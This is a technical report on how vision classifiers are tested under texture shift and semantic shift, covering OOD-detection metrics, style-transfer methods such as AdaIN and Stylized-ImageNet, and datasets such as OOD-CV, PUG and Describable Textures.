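# Texture Shift and Semantic Shift in Robustness Tests of Vision Models

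## Texture shift, semantic shift and what a test can ask

An image classifier is a program that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, and a good one makes few mistakes on new photographs of the same kind. Texture shift and semantic shift are two ways that later photographs can differ from those examples. In texture shift, familiar objects have unfamiliar surfaces, while in semantic shift the objects belong to classes that are not on the list. Researchers test vision models for both, sometimes with the same datasets, although the two tests require opposite behaviour.

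Suppose a classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal, including horses, is given three photographs: a horse in a field, the same horse edited so that a brick pattern covers it but its outline, legs and mane are unchanged, and a tapir, which is not one of the ten animals. The classifier should label both horse pictures "horse", since people can still recognize the animal under the brick pattern. No label on its list fits the tapir, so it should flag that image or decline to answer. A system that declines every odd-looking image will do badly on the brick horse, while one that always answers cannot get the tapir right.

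### Classifiers and textures

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer. The filters in its first layer respond to edges, and those in later layers respond to more complex things such as a nose or a face. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them, however far apart. Both kinds of network usually produce one number per class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%. There is no entry for "none of these", so the network has to divide the full 100% among its existing classes, even for the tapir.

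The usual training set is ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, such as chihuahua, ambulance and velvet. In-distribution (ID) images resemble a model's training images and belong to the same classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images differ from the training data in class or in appearance, and the term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which.

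Computer vision has no generally accepted definition of texture, as Andrearczyk and Whelan (2016) note in *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification*. This report follows *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) in defining a texture as an image, or a region of one, with spatially stationary statistics. This means that its statistical properties stay roughly the same from place to place, as they do in fur or brick. Position then carries no information, so *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a texture by the correlations between a network's filter responses, regardless of where in the image each response occurred.

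Whether something is a texture also depends on how much of it is in view. A great many bottles side by side form a texture because any part of the picture looks much like any other, whereas a single bottle is not a texture because its neck looks different from its base. Shape means an object's contours and the arrangement of its parts. It can be global (the outline) or local (the parts).

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture differently, by repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and suppresses it by smoothing the image. Smoothing removes most of the fine detail in fur but preserves the outlines of large bottles. The two definitions agree on most natural surfaces, but a result about "texture" under one may not hold under the other.

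### The formulas, and the disagreement about them

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. Covariate shift (a covariate is the statistician's word for an input variable) means that

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x).

In covariate shift, the images change but the rule that ties an image to its label stays the same. A model faces covariate shift when it is trained on daytime photographs and used at night, or trained on photographs and given drawings. Texture shift is covariate shift in which the texture of objects changes but their class does not. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also counts changes of geometry and texture as covariate shift.

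The training set contains no brick horses, so nobody can estimate P_train(y | x) for such an image from the data. The second half of the formula therefore has to be read loosely here, as a judgement that the people who labelled the training images would have called this one a horse too.

Semantic shift means that the training labels and the test labels have no member in common:

Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, so that P_train(y) = 0 for every test label y.

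*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), *ClusterMine* (2025) and *OODBench* (2026) all define it this way. *ImageNet-OOD* also introduces a test set of the same name, in which as little as possible changes except the class.

Other papers use these terms differently. One common definition of semantic shift is any change in P(y), the frequencies of the labels. It appears in a widely used survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes a test set with the same ten animals and twice as many horses, which contains nothing to reject. The survey also says that OOD test images should not share labels with the training data, so its formula is broader than intended. *Out-of-Distribution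 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) deliberately defines semantic shift broadly, to include changes in both label frequencies and label meanings.

A second variant places the change in P(y | x). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also require P(x) to stay fixed, while Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, allow it to change or stay the same. If P(x) is fixed, the photographs are the same as before but their correct labels are different, as when zoologists split one species into two. But photographs of tapirs are new, so P(x) changes along with the labels.

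There is also a practical objection to this definition, since an OOD detector has only the image to go on and so could not detect its target. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that if only the interpretation of the images changes, no test based on unlabelled images alone can reveal it. In practice, both papers are concerned with new classes. Wang and colleagues test with categories missing from ImageNet-1K, and Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a dog-versus-cat classifier.

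The definition furthest from the others comes from *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024), which splits each image into low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) and high frequencies (fine detail). Covariate shift leaves the distribution of the broad areas alone and changes the detail that goes with them; semantic shift does the reverse. This suits the paper's purpose of finding sensor faults and similar degradation, but it fits texture poorly, because large bricks painted across a horse alter the broad areas as well as the detail. The picture could then count as a semantic shift although the animal is the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, treats new classes as a form of covariate shift, which removes the distinction between covariate and semantic shift.

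Disjoint labels have the advantage that a person can check them by comparing the two lists of classes and then looking at the pictures. Looking at the pictures is necessary because a photograph labelled "sky" may contain a plane. The result does not depend on any model or on how often each class occurs. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies the rule to each image, counting it as OOD by class only if no object of a training class appears anywhere in it, including the background.

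The definition allows appearance to change along with class. A pencil sketch of a tapir, for example, is both a new class and a new style. Wang and colleagues observe that this also happens in standard benchmarks, such as when researchers test ImageNet models on scene photographs from the Places dataset. A detector that flags those images may be reacting to the new classes or to the change in appearance.

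### Three tasks that share the same images

Given a brick horse and a tapir, one can ask three separate things of a system.

*Accuracy under texture shift* measures only how often the classifier still gives the correct label, such as "horse". *New-class detection* measures how well the system distinguishes images of known classes from images of unknown ones, regardless of the label it gives. *Failure detection* measures how well the system recognises when its own answer is wrong, for whatever reason. Yang and colleagues' ImageNet-OOD paper describes a move in recent work from new-class detection towards failure detection, where an image counts as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if not.

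| Image and answer | Accuracy under texture shift | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick horse, "horse" | correct | should accept | should accept |
| Brick horse, "dog" | wrong | should accept | should flag |
| Tapir, any answer | not in the test | should flag | should flag |

The two tasks differ in the middle row. If the classifier mistakes the brick horse for a dog and the detector flags the image, the detector is wrong at new-class detection but right at failure detection. New-class detection is useful for collecting examples of new animals, while failure detection is useful for stopping bad answers from reaching a user. A score on one task doesn't measure performance on the other. In failure detection, whether an image counts as OOD also depends on the model. If a better classifier labels the same brick horse correctly, the image moves from OOD to ID, so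 the two models are tested on differently sorted images.

A model is usually expected to keep its answer under texture shift, but there are exceptions. In their survey, Yang and colleagues mention high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where one may want a model to reject anything that departs from its training data, even if it belongs to a familiar class. Viviers and colleagues note that a change in image statistics can indicate a fault in imaging equipment. For ordinary object recognition, the usual expectation applies. *ClusterMine* describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. The "full-spectrum" benchmark, on which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results, applies this standard in its scoring by counting covariate-shifted images as ID.

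*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no reason to expect a classifier that is good at its own classes to notice new ones. A network trained on cars and trucks learns whatever features separate the two. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network can label it a truck with high confidence, because it never had to learn the features that distinguish dogs from both. The paper also separates two kinds of doubt that detectors tend to conflate: doubt about which known label fits, and doubt about whether any of them does. If the known classes include cats and dogs, a blurry animal that could be either raises a lot of the first kind of doubt and perhaps none of the second.

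### Scores, thresholds and two summary numbers

In nearly all of this work, an OOD detector is a scoring rule plus a threshold. The rule gives each image a number, and the detector flags images that score below the threshold. The simplest widely used score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives its top class. Other scores measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features.

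Here are ten images with invented scores from the ten-animal classifier. Six show animals it has learned and four show animals it has not.

| Score | Image | Class in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | horse | yes |
| 0.95 | dog | yes |
| 0.91 | cow | yes |
| 0.88 | tapir | no |
| 0.84 | cat | yes |
| 0.72 | sheep | yes |
| 0.60 | okapi | no |
| 0.55 | brick horse | yes |
| 0.47 | armadillo | no |
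| 0.31 | octopus | no |

AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. It is named for the area under a curve, which equals this probability. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. Six ID and four OOD images make 24 pairs. Three of the ID images outscore the tapir, five outscore the okapi, and all six outscore the armadillo and the octopus, so the ID image scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 83%. A detector that scores at random gets 50% on average, and a perfect one gets 100%.

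The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that it accepts by mistake. To compute FPR at 95% TPR, one sets the threshold so that 95% of the ID images pass, then measures the FPR. Lower is better. With only six ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold is 0.55. The tapir and the okapi also pass, so the FPR is two in four, or 50%. On the full ImageNet-1K validation set, the threshold would let 47,500 of the 50,000 images pass. The threshold can be surprisingly lenient. For two ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ResNet-50, a top-class probability of 38% was enough for an image to pass.

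Now suppose the test's designer decides that brick horses look strange and labels the picture of one OOD. There are now five ID and five OOD images, and the ID image scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC rises to 92%. The threshold moves up to the sheep's score of 0.72. Only the tapir scores above it among the OOD images, so the FPR drops from 50% to 20%. The detector's scores are the same as before, but its results improve because a low score for the horse now counts as correct.

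Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images in the network's feature space. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. Cats and dogs overlapped in that space because the network could tell cats from trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Where the distinction strains

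For some classes, changing an object's texture also changes its class, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. ImageNet-1K includes classes for honeycomb and for brain coral, which people recognise by its winding grooves. If a honeycomb's texture is replaced with brick, the result is a brick slab. The correct label has changed, so the edited image is no longer a case of texture shift, and it would be unfair to penalise a model for no longer answering "honeycomb".

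ImageNet's honeycomb class also causes trouble when photographs of textures serve as "unknown" images. The Describable Textures Dataset, usually shortened to Textures, sorts photographs by pattern and is often used this way to test ImageNet models. Its "honeycombed" pictures range from bathroom tiles to the combs of bees. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, ran these pictures through a ResNet-50, which labelled 73.1% of them honeycomb. Some of those labels are right because the photograph shows a honeycomb, while others are mistakes about a tiled floor. Someone has to look at each picture to tell which is which, because the pattern name covers both. "Striped" has the same problem, since many striped things are zebras, which are also an ImageNet class. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution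 Detection*, noticed a few such overlaps with ImageNet's classes but kept the whole dataset so that their numbers would stay comparable with earlier ones.

This problem seems to affect a small minority of ImageNet classes. Andrearczyk and Whelan picked out 28 classes by eye for their strong texture, including stone wall, tile roof and velvet, but they were assembling a subset and did not try to count every such class. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) tested ImageNet-trained networks on texture-only counterparts of ImageNet images. Accuracy was above 50% on 15 classes, among them window screen and rapeseed, whose shapes are ill-defined, and below 2.5% on 343 classes. The count of 15 is a rough guide, because these figures depend on the networks as well as on the classes. The problem may be more typical of satellite imagery. Burgert and colleagues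 remark that many land-cover classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined more by texture-like patterns than by outline.

The other difficulty comes from the labels. In the ImageNet-OOD paper, Yang and colleagues imagine showing a cat to a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". Going by these labels, the cat belongs to a new class, and the system should flag it. But the training images would be the same if the classes were named "animal" and "vehicle" and the only animals photographed happened to be dogs. The cat would then be an animal of unfamiliar appearance, and the right answer would be "animal". The training images don't determine which answer is right. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift", and they excluded such candidates from their dataset.

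This report defines semantic shift by the labels as written, because the alternative is to guess what the network has learned and then grade it against that guess. The cat is therefore a new class, and a poor detection score from a two-class model reflects its labels as much as its detector. A longer list of labels leaves less doubt about what the model has learned, since a model with separate classes for chihuahuas and German shepherds has had to learn more than "animal". Some doubt remains even with a longer list, because the labels themselves can be ambiguous. ImageNet-1K's label for the orangutan gives both the common name and *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is only the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the common name but not the species name. Bitterwolf and colleagues decided that such an animal cannot count as OOD, because they require a test image to fall outside every name given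 to a training class.

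## Building images with changed texture and an unchanged class

Measuring accuracy under texture shift requires many images whose texture has changed but whose original label is still correct, such as a horse with a brick texture. Researchers can use a program to give ordinary photographs a new texture, search for photographs of real objects with unusual surfaces, or render the same 3D model with several different textures. The first method takes the least work because it reuses photographs that already have labels, and it has produced the best-known test sets, but it is also the most likely to make a label wrong.

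### Describing a texture with a Gram matrix

Changing a texture automatically requires a numerical description of it. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* takes one from VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Each filter in a layer of the network produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers giving the strength of the filter's response at every position in the image. Write F_ik for the response of filter i at position k. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of filters:

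G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

An entry is large when both filters respond strongly in the same places. Suppose a layer has two filters and the image has three positions. If the first filter's responses are 3, 0 and 1 and the second's are 2, 0 and 4, their shared entry is 3×2 + 0×0 + 1×4 = 10. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters only changes the order of the terms, so the sum stays 10. Shuffling only the second filter's responses, to 0, 2 and 4, lowers the sum to 4. The matrix therefore shows which features occur together but not where in the picture they occur, which makes it a suitable description of a texture.

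To make a new sample of a texture, the program starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the image's Gram matrices match those of the original in several layers. For natural textures, the results are almost indistinguishable from the source. A photograph of an object comes out as a jumble that keeps small pieces of the original but loses their overall arrangement. The pieces get larger as the program matches more layers, because filters in later layers cover more of the image. The method sometimes fails on very regular man-made structures. The paper gives brick walls as an example, so brick textures might take extra work.

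The same paper trained a linear classifier to classify ImageNet photographs from Gram matrices alone. With matrices from the last pooling layer, the correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of validation images, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19 network. Statistics that ignore position thus carry nearly all the information that this network used. Replacing these statistics in a test image can therefore remove most of what such a network relies on, and statistics taken from a picture of a recognisable object may carry information about that object's class into the test image.

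Gram matrices may not match what people see as texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) studied Gram matrices from several networks and found a mismatch with human perception.

### From texture synthesis to style transfer

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, turned this description into a way of repainting photographs. Their program takes a content image, such as a photograph of a horse, and a style image, such as a painting. It again starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels to minimise

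L_total = α L_content + β L_style.

The content term compares the new image with the photograph, position by position, in one of the later layers of VGG-19. This keeps the horse's legs and mane where they were. The style term compares the new image's Gram matrices with those of the painting in five layers, from early to late. Gram matrices ignore position, so brushstrokes anywhere in the picture can reduce this term. The numbers α and β weight the two terms.

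Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image satisfies both the content term and the style term perfectly. A heavy weight on style makes the result look like the painting but leaves hardly anything of the photograph, while a heavy weight on content keeps the horse clear but makes the new texture weak. The designer of a test set has to choose a balance, which affects how many images still fit their original labels.

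Paintings can supply the texture because, as *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (2016) explains, one can interpret a painting's artistic style as a visual texture. The method also works with a photograph of fur or gravel.

### AdaIN: replacing means and variances

The original procedure is slow because it optimises every picture separately. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the optimisation with a single formula, usually shortened to AdaIN:

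AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is one feature map of the photograph, and y is the same filter's feature map for the style image. The mean and standard deviation over all positions are μ and σ. The formula replaces the mean and standard deviation of x with those of y.

For example, a filter that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke might have responses of 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1 at five positions in the photograph. These have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5 and −0.5. If the filter's responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, multiplying by 4 and adding 10 gives 8, 8, 18, 8 and 8. The filter now responds strongly everywhere, as it does in the painting, but the peak is still at the third position, where it was in the photograph.

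A complete stylization has three steps:

1. The early layers of VGG-19 turn the photograph and the style image into feature maps.
2. AdaIN adjusts each of the photograph's feature maps in the way just shown.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, and it also works on styles that were not in the training data. On a graphics card of the time, AdaIN took 0.027 seconds to stylize a 256-pixel image, while the iterative method took about 14 seconds. At those speeds, stylizing all of ImageNet-1K would take about ten hours with AdaIN and seven months with the iterative method.

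AdaIN matches fewer statistics than the Gram method because it treats each filter separately and does not capture which filters respond together. Leaving out this information seems tolerable. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* had already produced interesting textures from the averages of 1,024 feature maps, compared with about 852,000 numbers in its full model. Huang and Belongie also report similar results from training their decoder to match Gram matrices instead.

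### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN to build Stylized-ImageNet, a restyled copy of all of ImageNet-1K in which each photograph kept its original label. They took the styles from 79,434 paintings from a data-science competition on Kaggle. For each photograph, the program picked one painting at random, cropped it to a square, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and applied its style at full strength.

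Choosing the paintings at random keeps the new texture from predicting the label across the dataset. A painting full of horses might push a classifier towards "horse", since the statistics of a picture can carry class information, but its texture is as likely to be applied to a photograph of a teapot as to one of a horse.

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs had the correct class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary validation images and 16.4% of stylized ones. The network may have relied on texture that stylization removed, or stylization may have made the images impossible for any classifier to identify. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on stylized images, and it reached 79.0% on stylized validation images. Most of the stylized images must therefore still contain enough information to identify the class.

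They also used BagNets to test whether the texture that predicts the class was gone. BagNets are modified ResNet-50 networks in which each feature depends on only a small patch of the image. A BagNet-9 processes patches of 9 by 9 pixels and adds up the evidence from all of them, ignoring their arrangement. It can detect fur or feathers, but not how a horse's legs join its body. All figures in the table are top-five accuracies in percent.

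| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained on ordinary, tested on stylized | Trained and tested on stylized images | Trained on stylized, tested on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

I think the most convincing evidence comes from comparing the first and third columns, where each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on. The unrestricted network keeps 85% of its accuracy when both training and test images are stylized, while BagNet-33 keeps 57%, BagNet-17 36% and BagNet-9 14%. Small patches are enough to do fairly well on ImageNet but are nearly useless on the stylized version.

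Small patches of the stylized images keep some class information, since BagNet-9's top-five accuracy is 10.0% and guessing five of the 1,000 classes at random would give 0.5%. The BagNet result could also reflect lost local contours as well as lost texture, because a patch that once showed the edge of an ear now shows brushstrokes. Geirhos and colleagues started their stylized training from networks that had already learned ordinary ImageNet, so the last column is weaker evidence than it looks that what a network learns from stylized images carries over to photographs.

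### Choosing where the new texture comes from

Paintings are useful sources of texture because they are numerous and varied, and most aren't close-ups of any ImageNet class. But they may contain too much fine detail, which Geirhos and colleagues suggest is one reason their network trained on stylized images performed worse on blurred pictures.

Textures can also come from photographs of surfaces. For a separate experiment, the same researchers collected 48 of these, three for each of 16 everyday categories, by searching the web for phrases such as "elephant texture". They used close-ups of skin or fur for animals and crowded pictures, such as rows of bottles, for man-made objects. Each of these textures has its own class, which suits cue-conflict images, where shape and texture point to different answers, but makes a plain test of texture shift ambiguous. If a network labels a horse with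 elephant skin "elephant", it may have failed to recognise the horse without its own coat, or it may have recognised the horse but given more weight to the skin.

A dataset sorted by pattern, such as Textures, falls between these two. Some of its pictures show honeycombs and other ImageNet classes, so a designer using it as a style source should remove those pictures first, or at least assign styles at random to keep style from correlating with the correct class.

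### Grading the severity

Stylized-ImageNet applies stylization only at its maximum level, which makes models hard to compare because many scores are close to the bottom. AdaIN can also produce weaker versions. A coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much of the adjusted feature maps is mixed with the photograph's original ones before the decoder turns them into a picture. In the five-position example, a coefficient of 0.5 averages the old and new responses, giving 4.5, 4.5, 12, 4.5 and 4.5. A coefficient of 1 gives the picture the full new style.

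At a coefficient of 0, the decoder reproduces the photograph imperfectly. A careful test should therefore use the coefficient-0 pictures as its baseline. Otherwise, any blur that the decoder adds will count as an effect of texture. The coefficient also doesn't measure difficulty, so 0.5 isn't necessarily half as hard as 1 for people or for networks.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, stylized TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 of ImageNet's classes, at three levels. They compared an ordinary classifier with two that used a language model. In the "explicit" version, training pushes the network to treat two classes as similar when their written descriptions are similar. In the "implicit" version, the image features pass through a frozen piece of a language model before reaching the classifier. Both versions were more robust than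 the ordinary classifier as stylization increased.

How much of this advantage reflects robustness depends on the models' accuracy before stylization. On unstylized TinyImageNet, the explicit version scored 65.6%, the implicit version 60.0% and the ordinary classifier 58.7%. A model that starts about seven points ahead may stay ahead at every level without being any less sensitive to texture. Dividing each model's score by its own unstylized score would give a fairer comparison. The implicit version started only 1.3 points ahead of the ordinary classifier, so its advantage is harder to explain by starting accuracy.

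### Real objects with unusual surfaces

Stylized pictures do not look like photographs. An alternative is to find real objects with unusual surfaces, as Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) did in *OOD-CV* for ten kinds of rigid object, including cars and motorbikes. They searched the web with unlikely pairs of words, such as "car" with "hotdog" and "motorbike" with "batman". They then checked the results by hand and kept the images with only one unusual feature, which could be the object's texture, shape or pose, its surroundings, or the weather. This sorting seems unavoidable, because a search for a hot-dog car might return a car with hot dogs painted on it or a car shaped like a hot dog.

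At least two other people checked every annotation. Three annotators also removed training images that resembled the unusual ones too closely, so that the test textures would be new. The work took more than 650 hours for 2,632 images, and the team dropped bottles and televisions because it could not find enough examples. Each combination of object and kind of change has 52 images on average, which suggests about 500 for texture. With so few images, a gap of two or three points between two models could easily be due to chance.

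Zhao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on the ordinary images in their own dataset. Its top prediction was correct for 85.2% of ordinary test images and 76.2% of those with an unusual texture. Accuracy fell by 9 points for unusual texture, compared with 16 for unusual weather, 12 for unusual shape, and about 6.5 for unusual surroundings.

This loss is not comparable to the much larger fall from 92.9% to 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. Choosing among ten classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, even with five guesses at the latter. Zhao and colleagues also cropped each picture to the object. And real objects seldom change all of their surfaces at once, since a car with a painted body still has glass windows and rubber tyres. OOD-CV is better for estimating how a classifier will do on unusual vehicles on the road, while stylized images are better for testing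 what the network can do without any familiar texture.

The dataset also gives a reason to change only one thing at a time. When both texture and pose were unusual, accuracy fell to 61.9%, compared with the 64.8% expected from adding the separate losses of 9.0 and 11.4 points. If a texture test set also distorts shape, the accuracy loss attributed to texture will therefore include the loss from the distortion, and perhaps a little more from the combination.

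### Rendered objects with swapped surfaces

Computer graphics offers the most control. *PUG* (2023), from Meta's research laboratory FAIR and two partners in Montreal, used a video-game engine to produce several datasets. One of them, PUG: Animals, shows 70 animals in front of 64 backgrounds, at three sizes, from four camera angles and with four surfaces: the animal's normal one, grass, sky and asphalt. It contains every combination, for a total of 215,040 images. Each picture of an elephant therefore has three others that differ from it only in the elephant's surface. If a classifier gets one of these pictures right and another wrong, the change in surface caused the error.

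The label also remains correct in the sense that the 3D model is still the elephant the artist made, but a person might not be able to see it in the image. A grass-covered elephant on a lawn could be almost invisible, and the software would still record it as an elephant. A designer would want to check such combinations by eye or leave them out.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on animals with a single surface and tested it on the other three. It generalised better when training also included at least ten other animals with all four surfaces. A network trained on grass-covered animals relied much more on its training texture than one trained on the normal surfaces. The same project's PUG: ImageNet varies texture, along with pose, background, size and lighting, for ImageNet classes, so it can be used to test existing classifiers without first training them on rendered animals.

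The main weakness of rendered images is their limited realism. A network trained on photographs may misclassify a rendered elephant even when its skin is normal. Comparing each altered image with an otherwise identical one with normal skin controls for much of this effect, because both are rendered.

### Transformers and convolutional networks in 2021

Such test sets let researchers compare how well different kinds of network cope. In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted changes of appearance into four groups and tested each separately. A background shift changes only the surroundings. A corruption shift adds noise, blur or bad weather. A texture shift changes the object's texture but keeps its shape and structure. A style shift, as in a cartoon or an embroidery, changes both texture and shape. They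 used Stylized-ImageNet and cue-conflict images to test texture, and datasets of artworks and drawings, including ImageNet-R, to test style.

Despite their names, the groups overlap. The researchers say that a texture shift also alters the background and the individual pixels, as one would expect when a program repaints the whole picture.

Zhang and colleagues found that transformers did better than convolutional networks under texture shift, and larger transformers did better than small ones. DeiT-S/16, a small transformer, classified 13.1% of stylized images correctly, while BiT, a convolutional network of about the same size, classified 6.1% correctly. These figures come from one third of the dataset, because the rest was set aside for training. On ImageNet-R, DeiT-S/16 scored 25.9% and BiT 23.5%, so the transformer's advantage was much smaller when the style of the whole picture changed.

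The better network scored twice as high but still got about seven in eight stylized images wrong. A transformer with 32-by-32-pixel patches did better on stylized images than one with 16-by-16-pixel patches, although it did worse on ordinary ones. The researchers think this is because larger patches make a network rely less on local texture.

Zhao and colleagues found no such advantage in their real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T five times each, and both lost about the same amount under every kind of change. The use of different transformers may partly explain why the studies disagree. Swin-T mostly compares patches within limited windows, whereas DeiT lets every patch interact with every other. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the area over which DeiT's patches could interact, its bias toward shape over texture weakened. Another possibility is that the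 two kinds of network differ only when the change of texture is extreme.

Both results are old and concern fairly small networks that learned their features from ImageNet. They may not hold for models trained on much larger image collections. In 2026, Gowda and colleagues varied the training method, and their results suggest that small networks are still fragile. Their ordinary classifier, trained only on TinyImageNet, scored 10.6% on ImageNet-R, and the best language-guided version scored 15.0%.

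### What else stylization changes

A stylized picture of a horse takes its colours from the painting as well as its texture. Huang and Belongie show how to correct for this by shifting the painting's colours towards those of the photograph before applying its style. To test the effect of colour by itself, Geirhos and colleagues turned 160 pictures of objects grey and found that people and networks recognised them about as well as before. Lost colour therefore probably explains little of the drop in accuracy on stylized images for broad categories such as "car" and "bird", though it may explain more when the classes are similar species of bird.

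Style transfer also changes contours. It copies small local structures along with the statistics, so a straight edge may become wavy and a thin leg may break up into brushstrokes. Matching more of the later layers makes the copied structures larger. Some apparent dependence on texture could therefore be dependence on small pieces of shape.

A cruder method keeps the outline exact by cutting, for example, the shape of a horse out of a picture of bricks. This removes everything inside the outline, including the eyes and the lines between the legs. Geirhos and colleagues made such filled silhouettes as a check on their cue-conflict images. They considered the results much harder to interpret than those from style transfer, because the silhouettes do not separate texture from shape cleanly.

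Finally, some images become unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of their cue-conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks. They made these images with the slower iterative method, from clean photographs of single objects on white backgrounds. Stylized-ImageNet starts from ordinary photographs, many of them cluttered, and applies the style at full strength, so there is little reason to expect its images to be easier to recognise.

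### Checking that the labels survived

The first check is to train a network on the altered images. If it learns to classify them, as the ResNet-50 did with 79.0% accuracy, the images still contain class information. But the network may use traces that no person would notice, so people have to check the images too.

The laboratory method of Geirhos and colleagues is a reasonable model for checking labels, except that participants should have as long as they like to view each image. In the original experiments, participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The short exposure made the comparison with networks fairer, but a check of labels does not involve that comparison. Offering a list of categories is better than asking "is this a horse?", which invites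 people to agree. A full list is impractical with 1,000 classes, but participants can choose from the correct label and several plausible wrong ones. Different participants should label the original photographs using the same procedure, because some ImageNet pictures are hard to name even unaltered.

The choice of images to keep must not depend on the model under test. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 stylized images right, an accuracy of 40%. People recognise 800 of the images, and the model is right on 390 of those. Its accuracy on the images with a valid label is therefore about 49%, so including the images that people could not recognise lowered its score by about nine points. Dropping the images the model did worst on would also raise its score, but would not show whether the labels were valid.

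Classes that people recognise by their surface, such as honeycomb, will fail this check nearly every time, so the test should exclude them. Keeping the few honeycomb images that pass would leave only those in which the style transfer had not worked.

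## Using a texture dataset as images of unknown classes

A test of new-class detection needs images of things outside the classifier's list of classes. These images don't need class labels, so researchers can take them from almost any existing collection. They often use the Textures dataset, although it was built for a different purpose, which didn't require excluding objects from ImageNet's classes.

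### Photographs sorted by adjective

In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) wanted computers to describe surfaces in ordinary words, such as "striped" for a shirt or "veined" for a butterfly's wing. They started with 98 English words that psychologists had compiled while studying how people talk about texture. They dropped words about the form of a surface, such as "corrugated", and words with no definite look, such as "messy". They then merged near-synonyms, such as "coiled" and "corkscrewed", which left 47 words, including "banded", "freckled" and "zigzagged".

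They then entered these words and related terms into Google and Flickr and downloaded about 100,000 images. Paid online workers removed poor pictures and any that were not almost completely filled by a texture. Three workers voted on whether each remaining picture fitted its word. For each word, the researchers checked about 200 of the top-rated pictures themselves and kept 120, for a total of 5,640. These photographs are 300 to 640 pixels on a side, according to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*.

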